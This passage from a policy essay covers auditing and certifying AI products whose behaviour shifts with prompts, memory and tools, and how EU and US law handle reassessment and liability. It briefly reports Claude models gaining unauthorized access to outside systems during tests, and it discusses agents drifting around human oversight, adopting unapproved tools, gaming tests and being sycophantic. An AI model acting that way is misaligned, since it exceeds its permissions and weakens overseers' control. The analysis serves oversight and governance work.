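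Repeated probing during use addresses the problem of unrepresentative samples more directly. In the snapshot-then-probe method, an auditor puts a test question to a copy of a live conversation, then discards the copy. If the auditor picks conversations at random, unusual kinds of use appear in the sample about as often as they occur. Smaller changes take more probes to detect. Suppose the pharmacy site warns 97 percent of visitors about ibuprofen. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 90 percent, the auditor needs about 190 answers from before the change and 190 from after. Detecting a fall to 96 percent takes about 5,300 from before and 5,300 from after.

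Privacy is the main objection to probing, since the copied conversations belong to real people. Business customers already have a similar worry. Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days to catch attacks and misuse. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, from the analyst firm Forrester, points out that this matches the period in a White House framework for sharing new models with the government, which brings safety monitoring closer to possible government access. The matching periods give a hospital or law firm a reason to ask who can read the data, though they are not evidence that officials do. An auditor could ask for users' consent, or run the probes on the operator's own computers and take away only the totals.

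Reviewing logs after the fact has similar drawbacks and can miss incidents even when it covers a huge number of logs. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and that this set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated first pass flagged, and the search found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. This wider search covered mostly Anthropic's own testing and training records. An operator who searched customers' conversations on that scale would face far stronger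 objections.

### The Oxford proposals

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes several remedies for models that keep learning during use. These proposals are also worth trying on models with frozen weights, because stored text can change how a product built on one treats thousands of people.

A drift bound requires a system to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state, and to be evaluated again if it crosses the limit. If the weights are frozen, the bound would have to compare answers, for example the pharmacy site's warning rate at the audit and its rate today. Someone has to choose what to measure, and an operator would prefer a measure that makes its product look stable. An average can also hide a serious problem. In the example with 3,000 tests, the neglected 1 percent of use adds only 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate, which might be well inside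 the bound. Separate bounds for long histories, particular languages and vulnerable users would catch more problems but require more testing.

Update logs would record what a model had learned so that investigators could later work out how its behavior changed. The equivalent for a frozen model is a record of every change to its prompts, filters, memory and summaries. Such a record would have helped outsiders understand Grok's July 2025 failure. But memory logs contain users' private words. An operator could give the auditor only a hash of each entry and keep the text itself, to be opened if someone alleges harm. The hash would reveal later tampering, but it would not stop the operator from omitting an entry. Even a complete log would not show what effect each change had.

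The Initiative's most ambitious proposal is continuous certification, in which regulators would see a model's behavior in real time. This would need permanent staff and equipment, and it raises the privacy objection in its strongest form, since a government body would be watching what people ask. The Initiative itself worries that constant testing would teach the model to pass the tests rather than to be safe. Freezing the weights stops the model from learning this directly, but the developer may still train its next model on logs that include the tests, or an agent may save in its memory a test and the praise it earned. Discarding each tested copy prevents the second problem. Preventing the first requires the developer to keep test records out of its training data, which outsiders can't easily check.

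### A sample certificate

Suppose the wellness app's owner has rewritten the app's instructions and wants the app certified. The following invented entries show what a short certificate might contain.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | The app's served configuration: the weights file, system prompt, filters, memory software and summarizing model listed in the attached manifest |
| Capability | The auditor certifies no inability and assumes that the weights can produce harmful medical advice |
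| Tendency | In 3,000 conversations, each with a different simulated user, the app gave the ibuprofen warning 2,760 times (92 percent; 95 percent range 91 to 93). It never advised more than the maximum dose (upper limit 0.1 percent) |
| Contexts tested | English; up to 40,000 tokens; up to 50 earlier replies about painkillers; up to 30 memory notes |
| Outside the limits | The app removes older replies and notes before they reach the model. It refers questions in other languages to a pharmacist |
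| Text it must keep | The system prompt and the user's list of medicines, word for word, after every compaction |
| Checks in service | Each month, the auditor puts the ibuprofen question to copies of 200 conversations whose users have agreed. The certificate is suspended if fewer than 170 answers contain the warning |
| End | After six months, or at any change to the manifest that the auditor has not approved in advance |

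The monthly check would almost never suspend the certificate by chance while the true rate stayed at 92 percent. If the rate fell to 80 percent, a single round would detect the fall about 19 times in 20. But a single round would miss a fall to 88 percent about nine times in ten, and an owner who wanted to catch it would have to pay for more probes.

The users who agree to the check may also differ from those who refuse. Someone who has spent four months telling the app about pain and loneliness has more reason than most to keep the conversation private. If many such users refuse, the monthly rate will mostly reflect people with shorter, less personal histories, and the auditor will have to keep simulating the others.

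## When a change after approval requires a new assessment

The sample certificate for the wellness app ends if the manifest changes in any way the auditor has not approved in advance. Under the EU AI Act's looser rule, a high-risk AI system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new system, and its provider has to assess it again. This rule probably wouldn't cover the wellness app, because encouraging exercise and sleep is not one of the Act's listed high-risk uses. Screening job applications is, so a hiring tool is a better test case.

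### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change is a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is a change to an AI system, and it happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

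*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, illustrates the definition with a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyzes video recordings. If the vendor didn't anticipate these changes in its assessment, they are likely to be substantial.

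The definition applies to the system, which includes prompts, filters and tools, and it doesn't mention weights. CERRE's list of changes that could matter includes system prompts that unlock new capabilities, new filter settings, and new arrangements for human oversight. In one variant of the example, the HR department only lowers the shortlist cut-off and changes how much each criterion counts, using the vendor's settings page. The risks may change even though the code and training data stay the same.

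The condition about timing can be hard to apply because companies often test an update by sending it a random share of real users' requests. CERRE points out that such a trial could count as either research on a new version or deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, a provider might have to reassess the update before the trial, though the trial could reveal faults that the assessment would miss.

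Providers have most control over the condition that asks whether a change was foreseen. A vendor that expects to retrain its tool every month can describe and test the retraining in the initial assessment, which means more work at the start but fewer reassessments later. A planned update that makes the tool discriminate against older applicants may not be a substantial modification, but the tool still has to meet the high-risk requirements.

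Those requirements cover risk management, data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The definition doesn't specify how much a change must affect compliance with them. It is also unclear how much a system's use can expand before its purpose changes. CERRE assumes that moving from one listed use to another is substantial, but finds it less clear whether extending the retailer's tool from entry-level jobs to all its vacancies would be.

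### Who has to repeat the assessment

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The new assessment may take less work than the first one, because the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding manual on EU product law, allows a maker to skip tests of anything the change doesn't affect.

Under Article 25, the company that makes the modification becomes the provider of the modified system. If the retailer adds video analysis to the hiring tool, the retailer must assess the modified tool. A company also becomes the provider when it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk, for instance by building a CV filter on a rented chatbot. The chatbot's original provider must then supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out such uses.

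Gradual changes in use are harder to classify. CERRE describes a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. HR employees first use it to summarize CVs, and some later use it to compare candidates systematically. Nobody has decided to deploy a hiring tool, and there is no initial assessment to compare the new use against.

### Systems that keep learning

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and documented them. Article 15 also requires providers of these systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the input for later operations.

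A system that updates its weights clearly keeps learning, but the Act doesn't settle whether an agent with frozen weights and a growing memory does. Under Osmond and Jego's definition of learning, such an agent doesn't. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) read a related term in the Act, "adaptiveness after deployment", broadly enough to cover both in-context learning and memory.

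Article 15's description of a feedback loop fits memory well. For example, the hiring tool might reject three applicants from an evening college, save a note that such applicants are usually unsuitable, and read the note before ranking the next batch. A biased output would then have become an input without any change to the weights. If "learning" meant only weight updates, the duty to prevent feedback loops would not cover this case, which is one of the easiest ways to create them. Whether "learning" includes memory matters less for reassessment, because the general definition also exempts changes that the provider foresaw.

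### Three kinds of change in an agent

Nannini and colleagues divide an agent's changes into three groups:

- **Anticipated adaptation** includes choosing tools from a documented list, learning from examples within a session, and retrieving documents. It is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw it, tested it, documented it and assessed its risks.
- **Learning after deployment** includes updating the weights with users' data. It is a candidate for substantial modification if the initial assessment did not cover it.
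- **Emergent drift** includes finding new ways to use tools, building up memory that shifts what the agent does, straying beyond its documented uses, and finding ways around human oversight.

They consider emergent drift the hardest to handle because the provider may not notice it. EU product law also assumes that a modification happens at a specific time. The Blue Guide's test for software requires that the product's function or performance changes in an unanticipated way, that there is a new hazard or a higher risk, and that someone then makes the product available or puts it into service. This test works for a software patch but works badly for an agent whose behavior changes slightly each week on the same customer's computers.

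One proposal for detecting drift in an agent's behavior is for providers to save dated copies of its tool list, memory and operating rules, and to compare its behavior with the results of the original assessment. A difference beyond a set limit would trigger a review. Without a saved state to replay, a provider can't tell drift from the ordinary randomness of a language model.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot lawfully go on the EU market. This is reasonable, because a provider that can't detect a departure from the assessed behavior can't show that the agent still complies. But they wrote in April 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply that August, and legislators have since postponed the rules. Their conclusion also applies only to drift that can't be traced, and regular probes like those in the sample certificate would trace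 at least some drift.

The groups are useful, but a change's mechanism alone doesn't determine which one it belongs to. Nannini and colleagues observe that in-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, but the legal definition depends on whether the provider foresaw a change and on what the change does. A vendor that tested its tool with 10 examples foresaw in-context learning in general but not what the tool would do with 100, when a behavior that was rare at 10 may have become usual. Changes caused by memory can also belong to the anticipated group, since a vendor that sells a memory feature knows the memory will fill up and can test the tool with it full.

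### Four changes to a hiring tool

Suppose a vendor builds a hiring tool on a rented language model. The vendor assesses the tool with one system prompt, 20 graded sample applications, an empty memory, and access to an applicant database, a calendar and email. The law does not settle whether the following changes require a new assessment, so the answers here are judgments about how the definition should apply.

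Adding a system prompt instruction to write shorter summaries looks like maintenance, but adding one to prefer applicants who can start on Monday changes the ranking and could disadvantage anyone with a long notice period or children to look after. Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing test showed that the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. The vendor therefore has to run some tests to find out whether it needs a new assessment.

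The retailer pastes a thousand of its past hiring decisions into the prompt. The vendor tested in-context learning with only 20 examples, and the retailer's decisions may favor young men. Examples can affect a model's behavior as strongly as instructions, as they did for GPT-5 in the altered arithmetic test. If the retailer had fine-tuned the model on the same decisions, few people would doubt that the tool needed a new assessment. It should need one here too, unless the vendor's assessment covered this many examples from customers' own records.

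Over a year, recruiters correct the tool every day, and it saves their preferences as notes. No single note matters much and nobody can say when the tool changed, so it makes more sense to compare the whole memory with the one the vendor assessed. If the vendor tested 30 notes and the software allows no more than 30, the change was foreseeable and the vendor planned for it. If the vendor tested only an empty memory, the accumulated notes become a substantial modification once they affect compliance. Article 25 is then hard to apply, because the recruiters were only using the product as designed.

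**A tool the agent finds for itself.** The agent finds an online service that estimates personality from social media posts and starts using it to rank applicants. This is the clearest of the four cases because nobody assessed the new function or the new data. Article 25(4) requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but Nannini and colleagues point out that no agreement can exist with a supplier the agent selects while running.

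It is also the easiest case to prevent. The software can give the agent access only to approved tools, which is much safer than prompting it to avoid others. The approved list should still be short, because an agent that can use any of k tools at each of n steps has up to kⁿ possible sequences. Over 5 steps, 3 tools allow up to 243 sequences and 20 tools allow up to 3.2 million.

A product's context can also change when someone updates a different product. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second to watch for deterioration afterward. The second system uses the first one's scores to set its alarms. An update improves the scores for elderly patients, and the vendor declared it in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification of the scoring system. But the alarm system, which nobody has modified, now receives scores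 that differ from those its vendor tested it with, and it may perform worse.

### The separate test for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models use a different test to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a model provider itself. The European Commission considers the company a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

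A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Context involves no training computation, so a prompt of any length counts as zero. Counting the work of reading it would make little difference. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly two operations per weight to read one token, so reading a thousand examples with 200,000 tokens between them takes about

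2 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁶ operations

which is about 80 million times below the threshold for a model with systemic risk.

Most fine-tuning also falls far below the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so one pass through 500 replies of 200 tokens each would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations. In the earlier example of the two wellness apps, neither Tuned, whose owner fine-tuned the model, nor Notes, whose owner gave the model a memory file, would reach the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the criterion now and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

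Because the threshold is only indicative, a modification below it could still count. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, stress that the overarching rule in the Commission's guidelines is about generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A prompt that greatly raises a model's score could be seen as changing its capabilities, unless capability means the model's best possible performance, in which case the prompt has only revealed what the weights already supported. The Commission's AI Office also considers that modifications usually involve training on additional data.

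Practitioners seem to read the rule the same way. Endal and colleagues describe a company that sells GPT-4-based chatbots under its own brand, with its own prompts and retrieval from customers' documents. The company concluded that it was not a model provider. One co-author works for the firm that advised the company, so the case shows how advisers interpret the rule, not how a regulator would. Hacker and Holweg, whose classification Endal and colleagues cite, similarly classify retrieval and custom instructions as probably insubstantial changes. However, they classify fine-tuning as substantial, which is hard to reconcile with such a high threshold.

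When the original developer changes its own model, the Commission counts every version derived from the same large pre-training run as the same model, whatever its name. Under this reading, OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o would not have created a new model, as long as OpenAI built it from the same pre-training run. Later versions are still subject to scrutiny because the developer's duties continue throughout the model's life.

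The 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to help show compliance, comes closer to covering context. Signatories to its safety chapter must update their report on a model with systemic risk if they have reason to believe that their case for accepting its risks has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include material changes in what the model can do or tends to do, such as from new tools or more computing power per answer. Other examples are new uses, serious incidents, and evidence that earlier tests no longer hold. A developer that deliberately changes the model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

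Adding a tool can therefore trigger a new assessment under the Code even if the model isn't retrained. But the Code's safety chapter covers systemic risks, such as help with large cyberattacks, and a retailer's biased shortlist of job applicants is unlikely to qualify. The duty to reassess also falls on the model's developer, who may never see the retailer's prompt or the tool's memory. In most cases, only the rules for high-risk systems could require anyone to reassess how context affects applicants.

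### Dates and missing guidance

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems on the market before those dates have a further grace period. The vendor of a hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can keep selling the same type without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. A memory that fills up as designed doesn't obviously change the design. The tool could therefore behave quite differently by 2030 without ever having been assessed, while a competitor that launched in January 2028 would have needed an assessment. The vendor would also have a reason to avoid redesigning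 the memory, even to make it safer.

The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. They were still in preparation in June 2026, and none seem to have appeared by early December. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines in May on a related question, which systems are high-risk, and that more were due to follow. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that this draft covers agents that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. So an agent that collects CVs, compares them and books interviews could be high-risk even if each step looks harmless.

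Technical standards are also late. By October 2026, only one of the standards that would help companies show compliance had come out, and it covers quality management, according to the updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

CERRE's paper proposes that the missing guidelines describe the signs of a substantial modification, such as new functions or significant changes in performance, bias or robustness. The guidelines should also distinguish changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the people in charge, and give examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as existing EU guidance on medical software does. CERRE also wants clearer duties to share information, because a customer that modifies a tool has no direct duty to tell the original vendor.

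CERRE recommends that routine updates generally not trigger reassessment. It also suggests considering a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which CERRE's paper appeared. Companies like these would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification, though the periodic check would add to their work.

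### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already has a procedure for changes that a maker can foresee. Congress put it into law in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. A maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make the planned changes without applying again for each one.

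Suppose a company sells software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its plan would have these parts:

- **A description of the changes.** The company will retrain the software on images from new models of scanner, without altering its intended use.
- **A protocol for making and testing them.** The company specifies the data it will collect, the separate images it will use for testing, the scores that a new version must reach, and how it will release the update and inform users.
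- **An impact assessment.** The company sets out the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the protocol controls the risks, and considers what happens when several changes combine.

If a retrained version misses a required score, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to detect tumors as well, it generally needs a new submission.

The EU's exemption for foreseen changes resembles such a plan, but with less outside control. FDA reviewers read the plan before the maker uses it. In the EU, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for nearly all of the listed high-risk uses. Nannini and colleagues note that only biometric systems require an outside assessor. A hiring-tool vendor can therefore write its own list of foreseen changes and judge for itself whether the list is adequate, though an authority could challenge it later. The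 vendor might write that the tool "adapts to user feedback" and treat every later change as foreseen. The Commission could prevent this by adopting in its guidelines the FDA's expectation that each change be specific enough to test.

Changes that users cause are harder to list, but the FDA's guidance allows for automatic changes and for changes that differ between hospitals or patients. A plan could therefore in principle cover a memory that adapts to each recruiter. Although the vendor can't know what recruiters will tell the tool, its plan can describe what the tool may save, such as up to 30 notes, drawn only from recruiters' corrections, with none about age, health or family.

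For the protocol, the vendor could simulate 200 recruiters, some prejudiced, and let each fill a memory. It would then submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or age, and compare the rankings with those from an empty memory. The tests have to include full memories because the effects may appear suddenly, as they did in Shao and colleagues' customer service agent.

Such a plan covers foreseeable kinds of change within limits that software can enforce. It can't cover a tool that the agent hasn't discovered yet, so the software should block new tools until someone has assessed them. Real recruiters may also behave in ways that no simulated recruiter did, which is a reason to keep checking the recruiting system in use even if it passed every planned test.

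### Too many reassessments or too few

Requiring an assessment for every change could delay urgent repairs, such as OpenAI's edit to GPT-4o's system prompt to make the model less sycophantic. ChatGPT was not a high-risk system under EU law, but a hospital or recruitment service could face a similar emergency. If the provider had to complete a new assessment before releasing a fix, users would keep receiving the faulty version. A sensible exception would let providers make urgent safety fixes at once and test them fully within a few days.

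Frequent reassessment also discourages improvements, but a rule that exempts every small update can allow small changes to add up to a large one. Suppose the hiring tool shortlists 30 percent of male applicants and 29 percent of equally qualified women when the vendor assesses it. The vendor updates it monthly and accepts any update that widens the gap by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. After 12 accepted updates, the gap could be 13 points.

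The vendor can avoid this by comparing each update with the version it originally assessed. If it limited the gap to 3 points, it would have to stop at the third update. The comparison would catch some of the problems that CERRE's periodic check would catch, and sooner. The periodic check would still be useful for problems the vendor doesn't measure, such as a new disadvantage for applicants with disabilities.

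A limit that automatically reopens an assessment will cause some false alarms. If a monthly check has a 5 percent chance of raising one by luck, a vendor whose tool never changes has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Requiring two bad months in a row reduces this to about 3 percent, but a tool that had started to discriminate would keep ranking applicants for at least another month before the vendor had to reassess it.

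## Who is responsible for behavior acquired in context

The hiring tool keeps rejecting applicants while its vendor waits for a second bad month, and a new assessment does not help applicants already rejected. Responsibility for such harm is hard to assign when the behavior came from context, because the developer, the operator, the user and strangers may each have written part of that context.

Suppose a user of the wellness app takes two drugs for high blood pressure, an ACE inhibitor and a water tablet. After four months of chatting with the app, the user hurts their back and asks whether they can take ibuprofen every day until the pain goes. The app replies that it should be fine. Three weeks later the user is in hospital with kidney damage, a known danger of combining those three drugs.

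### Four meanings of "responsible"

Someone caused the injury if it would probably not have happened without what they did. By that standard, the user caused it by swallowing the tablets, and so did whoever wrote the text that led to the reply. To be to blame, a person must also have failed to take reasonable care. The law doesn't always require blame for someone to owe compensation. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its defective product does, however careful it was. A developer may also have a duty to prevent future harm. If it learns that several apps built on its model leave out drug warnings, it may have to tell their owners, even if it did nothing wrong in releasing the model.

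An investigator who has the whole context can look for causes by deleting one part of it and running the model again many times, much as Chlon and Huang do. Suppose the app fails to warn in 45 percent of runs with its full context, but in only 3 percent once the investigator removes both the system prompt and the history. Of the failures with the full context, the share that would not have happened without those texts is at least

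(0.45 − 0.03) / 0.45 ≈ 93 percent

American civil courts generally ask whether something was more likely than not a cause, so 93 percent would be more than enough. If removing only the prompt lowers the failure rate to 10 percent, and removing only the history does the same, then by this formula each text was necessary for at least 78 percent of the failures. The two figures add up to more than 100 percent because many failures needed both texts. Replays can therefore show that a text mattered, but not how to divide the blame or the damages.

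### Five sources of the same advice

The app's reply could have come from any of five places:

- **Training.** The model gives the same reassurance in an empty conversation, because its training data treated ibuprofen as harmless.
- **The operator's prompt.** The app's owner instructed the model not to put people off with warnings.
- **The user's conversation.** The user complained for weeks about nagging and said, untruthfully, that a doctor had approved the ibuprofen.
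- **A third party's document.** The app searched the web and copied in a page from a company that sells painkillers.
- **Memory that the agent wrote.** In the second month, the user mentioned that a single tablet had caused no trouble. The app saved the note "tolerates ibuprofen well, no warnings needed" and has loaded it ever since.

| Source | Who had control | What they could foresee | Who can inspect and correct it | Who benefits |
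|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | The error itself, with ordinary medical testing | The developer can retrain; the operator can test the model and add a warning | Developer and every operator |
| Operator's prompt | Operator | Fewer warnings, as intended | Operator, within minutes | Operator |
| User's conversation | User, over the words; operator, over how much history the app loads | Pressure of this kind, but not the exact words | The user can read the chat; the operator can shorten the history | Operator, and a user who dislikes nagging |
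| Third party's document | Author, over the page; operator, over the search | That some web pages are wrong | The author can correct the page; the operator can block it | Operator, and an author who sells the product |
| Agent's memory | Operator, over the rule for saving notes | That notes lose details, but not this note | Operator, and the user if the app displays its notes | Operator and user |

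Responsibility is easiest to assign when the prompt caused the behavior, because the owner wrote the instruction, could predict its effect, and could have deleted it at any time. The developer is then only slightly responsible, unless its model drops serious drug warnings at the slightest hint from an operator. If training caused the behavior, the developer is most responsible, but an owner who sells health advice should also have tested the model on some common drug questions before launch.

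The user chose their words but could not have known what effect they would have. Someone who asks an app to stop nagging is not asking it to hide a danger to their kidneys. The lie about the doctor is more serious, and the user is partly to blame for the injury. But a pharmacist who heard the same lie would probably still have mentioned the risk, and the owner could have prevented such complaints from affecting drug warnings.

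Blame for the web page's effect depends largely on whether its author made an honest mistake or planted text to manipulate AI systems. An author who planted it is more to blame than the owner, but the owner still chose to let the app take drug advice from the open web.

People can be responsible for the memory note even though no person wrote it. The app's owner chose the software that saves notes, the rule for what it saves, and whether users can see the result. For a similar reason, Osmond and Jego criticize Singapore's guidance for describing a system without human oversight as having "full control". They say this draws attention away from the prompts and permissions that people set.

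Benefit is the weakest of the four tests, because the user also benefits from an app that remembers them, and a charity's free app could do the same damage as a commercial one. Benefit is a better reason for making someone pay than for blaming them, since it seems fair that whoever profits from a risk should pay when it goes wrong.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Philosophers were discussing machines that change during use long before chatbots had memory. In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that such machines leave nobody to hold responsible. Set out in steps, with the first premise made explicit, the argument is:

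1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict its behavior.
2. The makers and operators of traditional machines could do this, so people rightly held them responsible.
3. The maker or operator of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold the maker or operator morally or legally responsible for what it does.
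5. Society will not realistically give up such machines, so it faces a gap where responsibility used to be.

Matthias meant machines based on neural networks, genetic algorithms and agent architectures. The third premise can also apply to a model with frozen weights, because nobody can predict what it will do in every context. Of the five versions of the wellness app, the one with the memory note fits his argument best, because no person chose the note's wording and the owner could not have predicted which of ten thousand users would get it.

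A leading reply rejects the first premise. Someone who keeps a tiger can't predict when or whom it will attack, but knows that it might and chose to keep it. The owner of the wellness app likewise chose to sell a product whose answers change with use. On this view, unpredictability doesn't excuse anyone and is a reason to take more care.

The reply is strongest for compensation and the duty to prevent harm, which don't require anyone to have predicted the particular injury. It is weaker for blame. If the owner tested the app with full memories, limited what it could save, checked real conversations every month, and still missed one very unusual note, it would be hard to say what the owner did wrong. Matthias could fairly answer that compensating the victim doesn't identify anyone who deserves blame. But it is also hard to find someone to blame when a carefully tested medicine has a rare side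 effect, and people accept that as long as somebody compensates the patient and investigates. The remaining gap is therefore narrower than the one Matthias described, and it isn't unique to AI.

### Foreseeing a context and foreseeing susceptibility

In more practical terms, a developer can argue that nobody could have tested the user's four months of messages because they did not exist when the developer released the model. OpenAI makes a related argument in a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the shooter's plan and no legal obligation to give a warning that might have stopped the attack.

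The other side can answer that a developer doesn't need to know the particular context to know that context changes its model. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges than in short ones, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. Studies of persona drift and memory have since measured similar effects in many models. The test for foreseeability in American negligence law is usually whether a careful person would have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events.

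Put so broadly, this answer would make developers liable for everything, since any language model will produce something harmful in some context. It is more convincing when the injured person can name a kind of context, a kind of harm and a precaution. For example, they could argue that months of friendly history can weaken drug warnings, and that the app could have checked every drug question against a list of interactions. That is specific enough for the app's owner to have acted on. The developer could still argue that it had little reason to expect trouble with painkillers, because in Bensal and colleagues' tests, stored memories rarely led GPT-5.2 to adopt users' mistakes about science and medicine.

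Courts also weigh the cost of a precaution. *Operational Agency* (2026), which discusses blame for what AI systems do, applies a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. For an AI system, B would be the cost of measures such as content filters or human oversight. Suppose that checking drug questions would cost the app's owner $40,000 a year and prevent every such injury. Without the check, one user in 10,000 suffers kidney damage each year, at a cost of $150,000. With 10,000 users, the expected loss is $150,000 a year, so skipping the check is negligent. With 1,000 users, the expected loss is only $15,000, and by this formula the owner may skip it.

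Those thousand users face the same risk as the ten thousand. If the developer could build the check once and offer it to a hundred small apps, the cost per app would be far lower, and the formula would then count against the developer. The result depends heavily on which company's costs a court considers.

### Who counts as a maker under the new EU law

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers products that go on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from December 9, which had left products launched that day outside both the old law and the new one.

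EU product liability law now explicitly treats software as a product. According to the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, this includes AI systems and software used over the internet. The recitals also state that information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of an e-book, for example. That could be a serious obstacle to a claim by someone injured by bad advice. In the *Krone* case, under the old law, the EU's top court held that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product.

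Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, considers a person with a fever who asks a chatbot for medical advice. He concludes that the maker of the phone or computer would not be liable, and he doubts that the Directive covers a standalone online chatbot. That doubt is hard to reconcile with the recital that includes online software. Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same tip for everyone, the wellness app generated its reply by processing this user's question and history. A court could reasonably treat that reply as a software malfunction, but none has ruled on the question because the Directive does not apply yet.

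A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users, so an owner who labels the app "for exercise and sleep only" can still be liable if users predictably ask about painkillers. Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company's terms of service cannot exclude its liability to the injured person.

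Under the Directive, a maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product was sold, but not when the defect comes from software within the maker's control. A maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The wellness app's owner can update it at any time, so the owner could not defend the reply by showing that the app gave good advice in its first month. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) raises the possibility, based on the draft Directive, that a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning lies beyond its maker's control. The final text makes that unlikely for a hosted service. The argument could be stronger for a developer that released its weights for download and cannot update other people's copies.

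Several companies can be liable for one product:

- The app's owner counts as a manufacturer, because the owner developed the app and sells it under its own name.
- The model's developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component. It escapes if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the app or to the owner's instructions, as it might if the owner's prompt caused the bad advice.
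- Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes its manufacturer. A clinic that replaced the app's memory software and offered the result to patients could be in this position. A user who only changes their own copy by talking to it could not.

Developers who share free, open-source software outside any business activity are exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is not. Whoever wrote the misleading web page would not be liable under the Directive, and the page would not reduce what the app's owner has to pay. A court could reduce the payment because of the user's own fault, such as the lie about the doctor.

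Makers have another defense if the most advanced scientific knowledge available while they controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. Individual countries may restrict this defense. It will be difficult to use for effects of long conversations and memory already reported in published research.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. It does not cover discrimination alone, so an applicant whom the hiring tool rejected unfairly would have to rely on other laws. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over carelessness, but formally withdrew it on October 6, 2025, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Such claims still depend on national law.

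### Whether memory counts as learning

When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the product's ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. Under the recitals, a maker who designs a product capable of unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm that behavior causes. Neither passage settles whether a growing memory file counts as learning.

Osmond and Jego's definition would exclude in-context learning, because the weights stay the same. Izquierdo Grau reaches nearly the opposite result, arguing that the provision should apply to generative AI, which keeps learning from its surroundings, and not to systems whose behavior stays the same after deployment. In most current products, the surroundings change the answers but not the weights. His test is still closer to the Directive's purpose of protecting people from what a product does, wherever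 its software stores the cause. In-context learning would then also count, at least when the product carries the examples from one conversation into the next.

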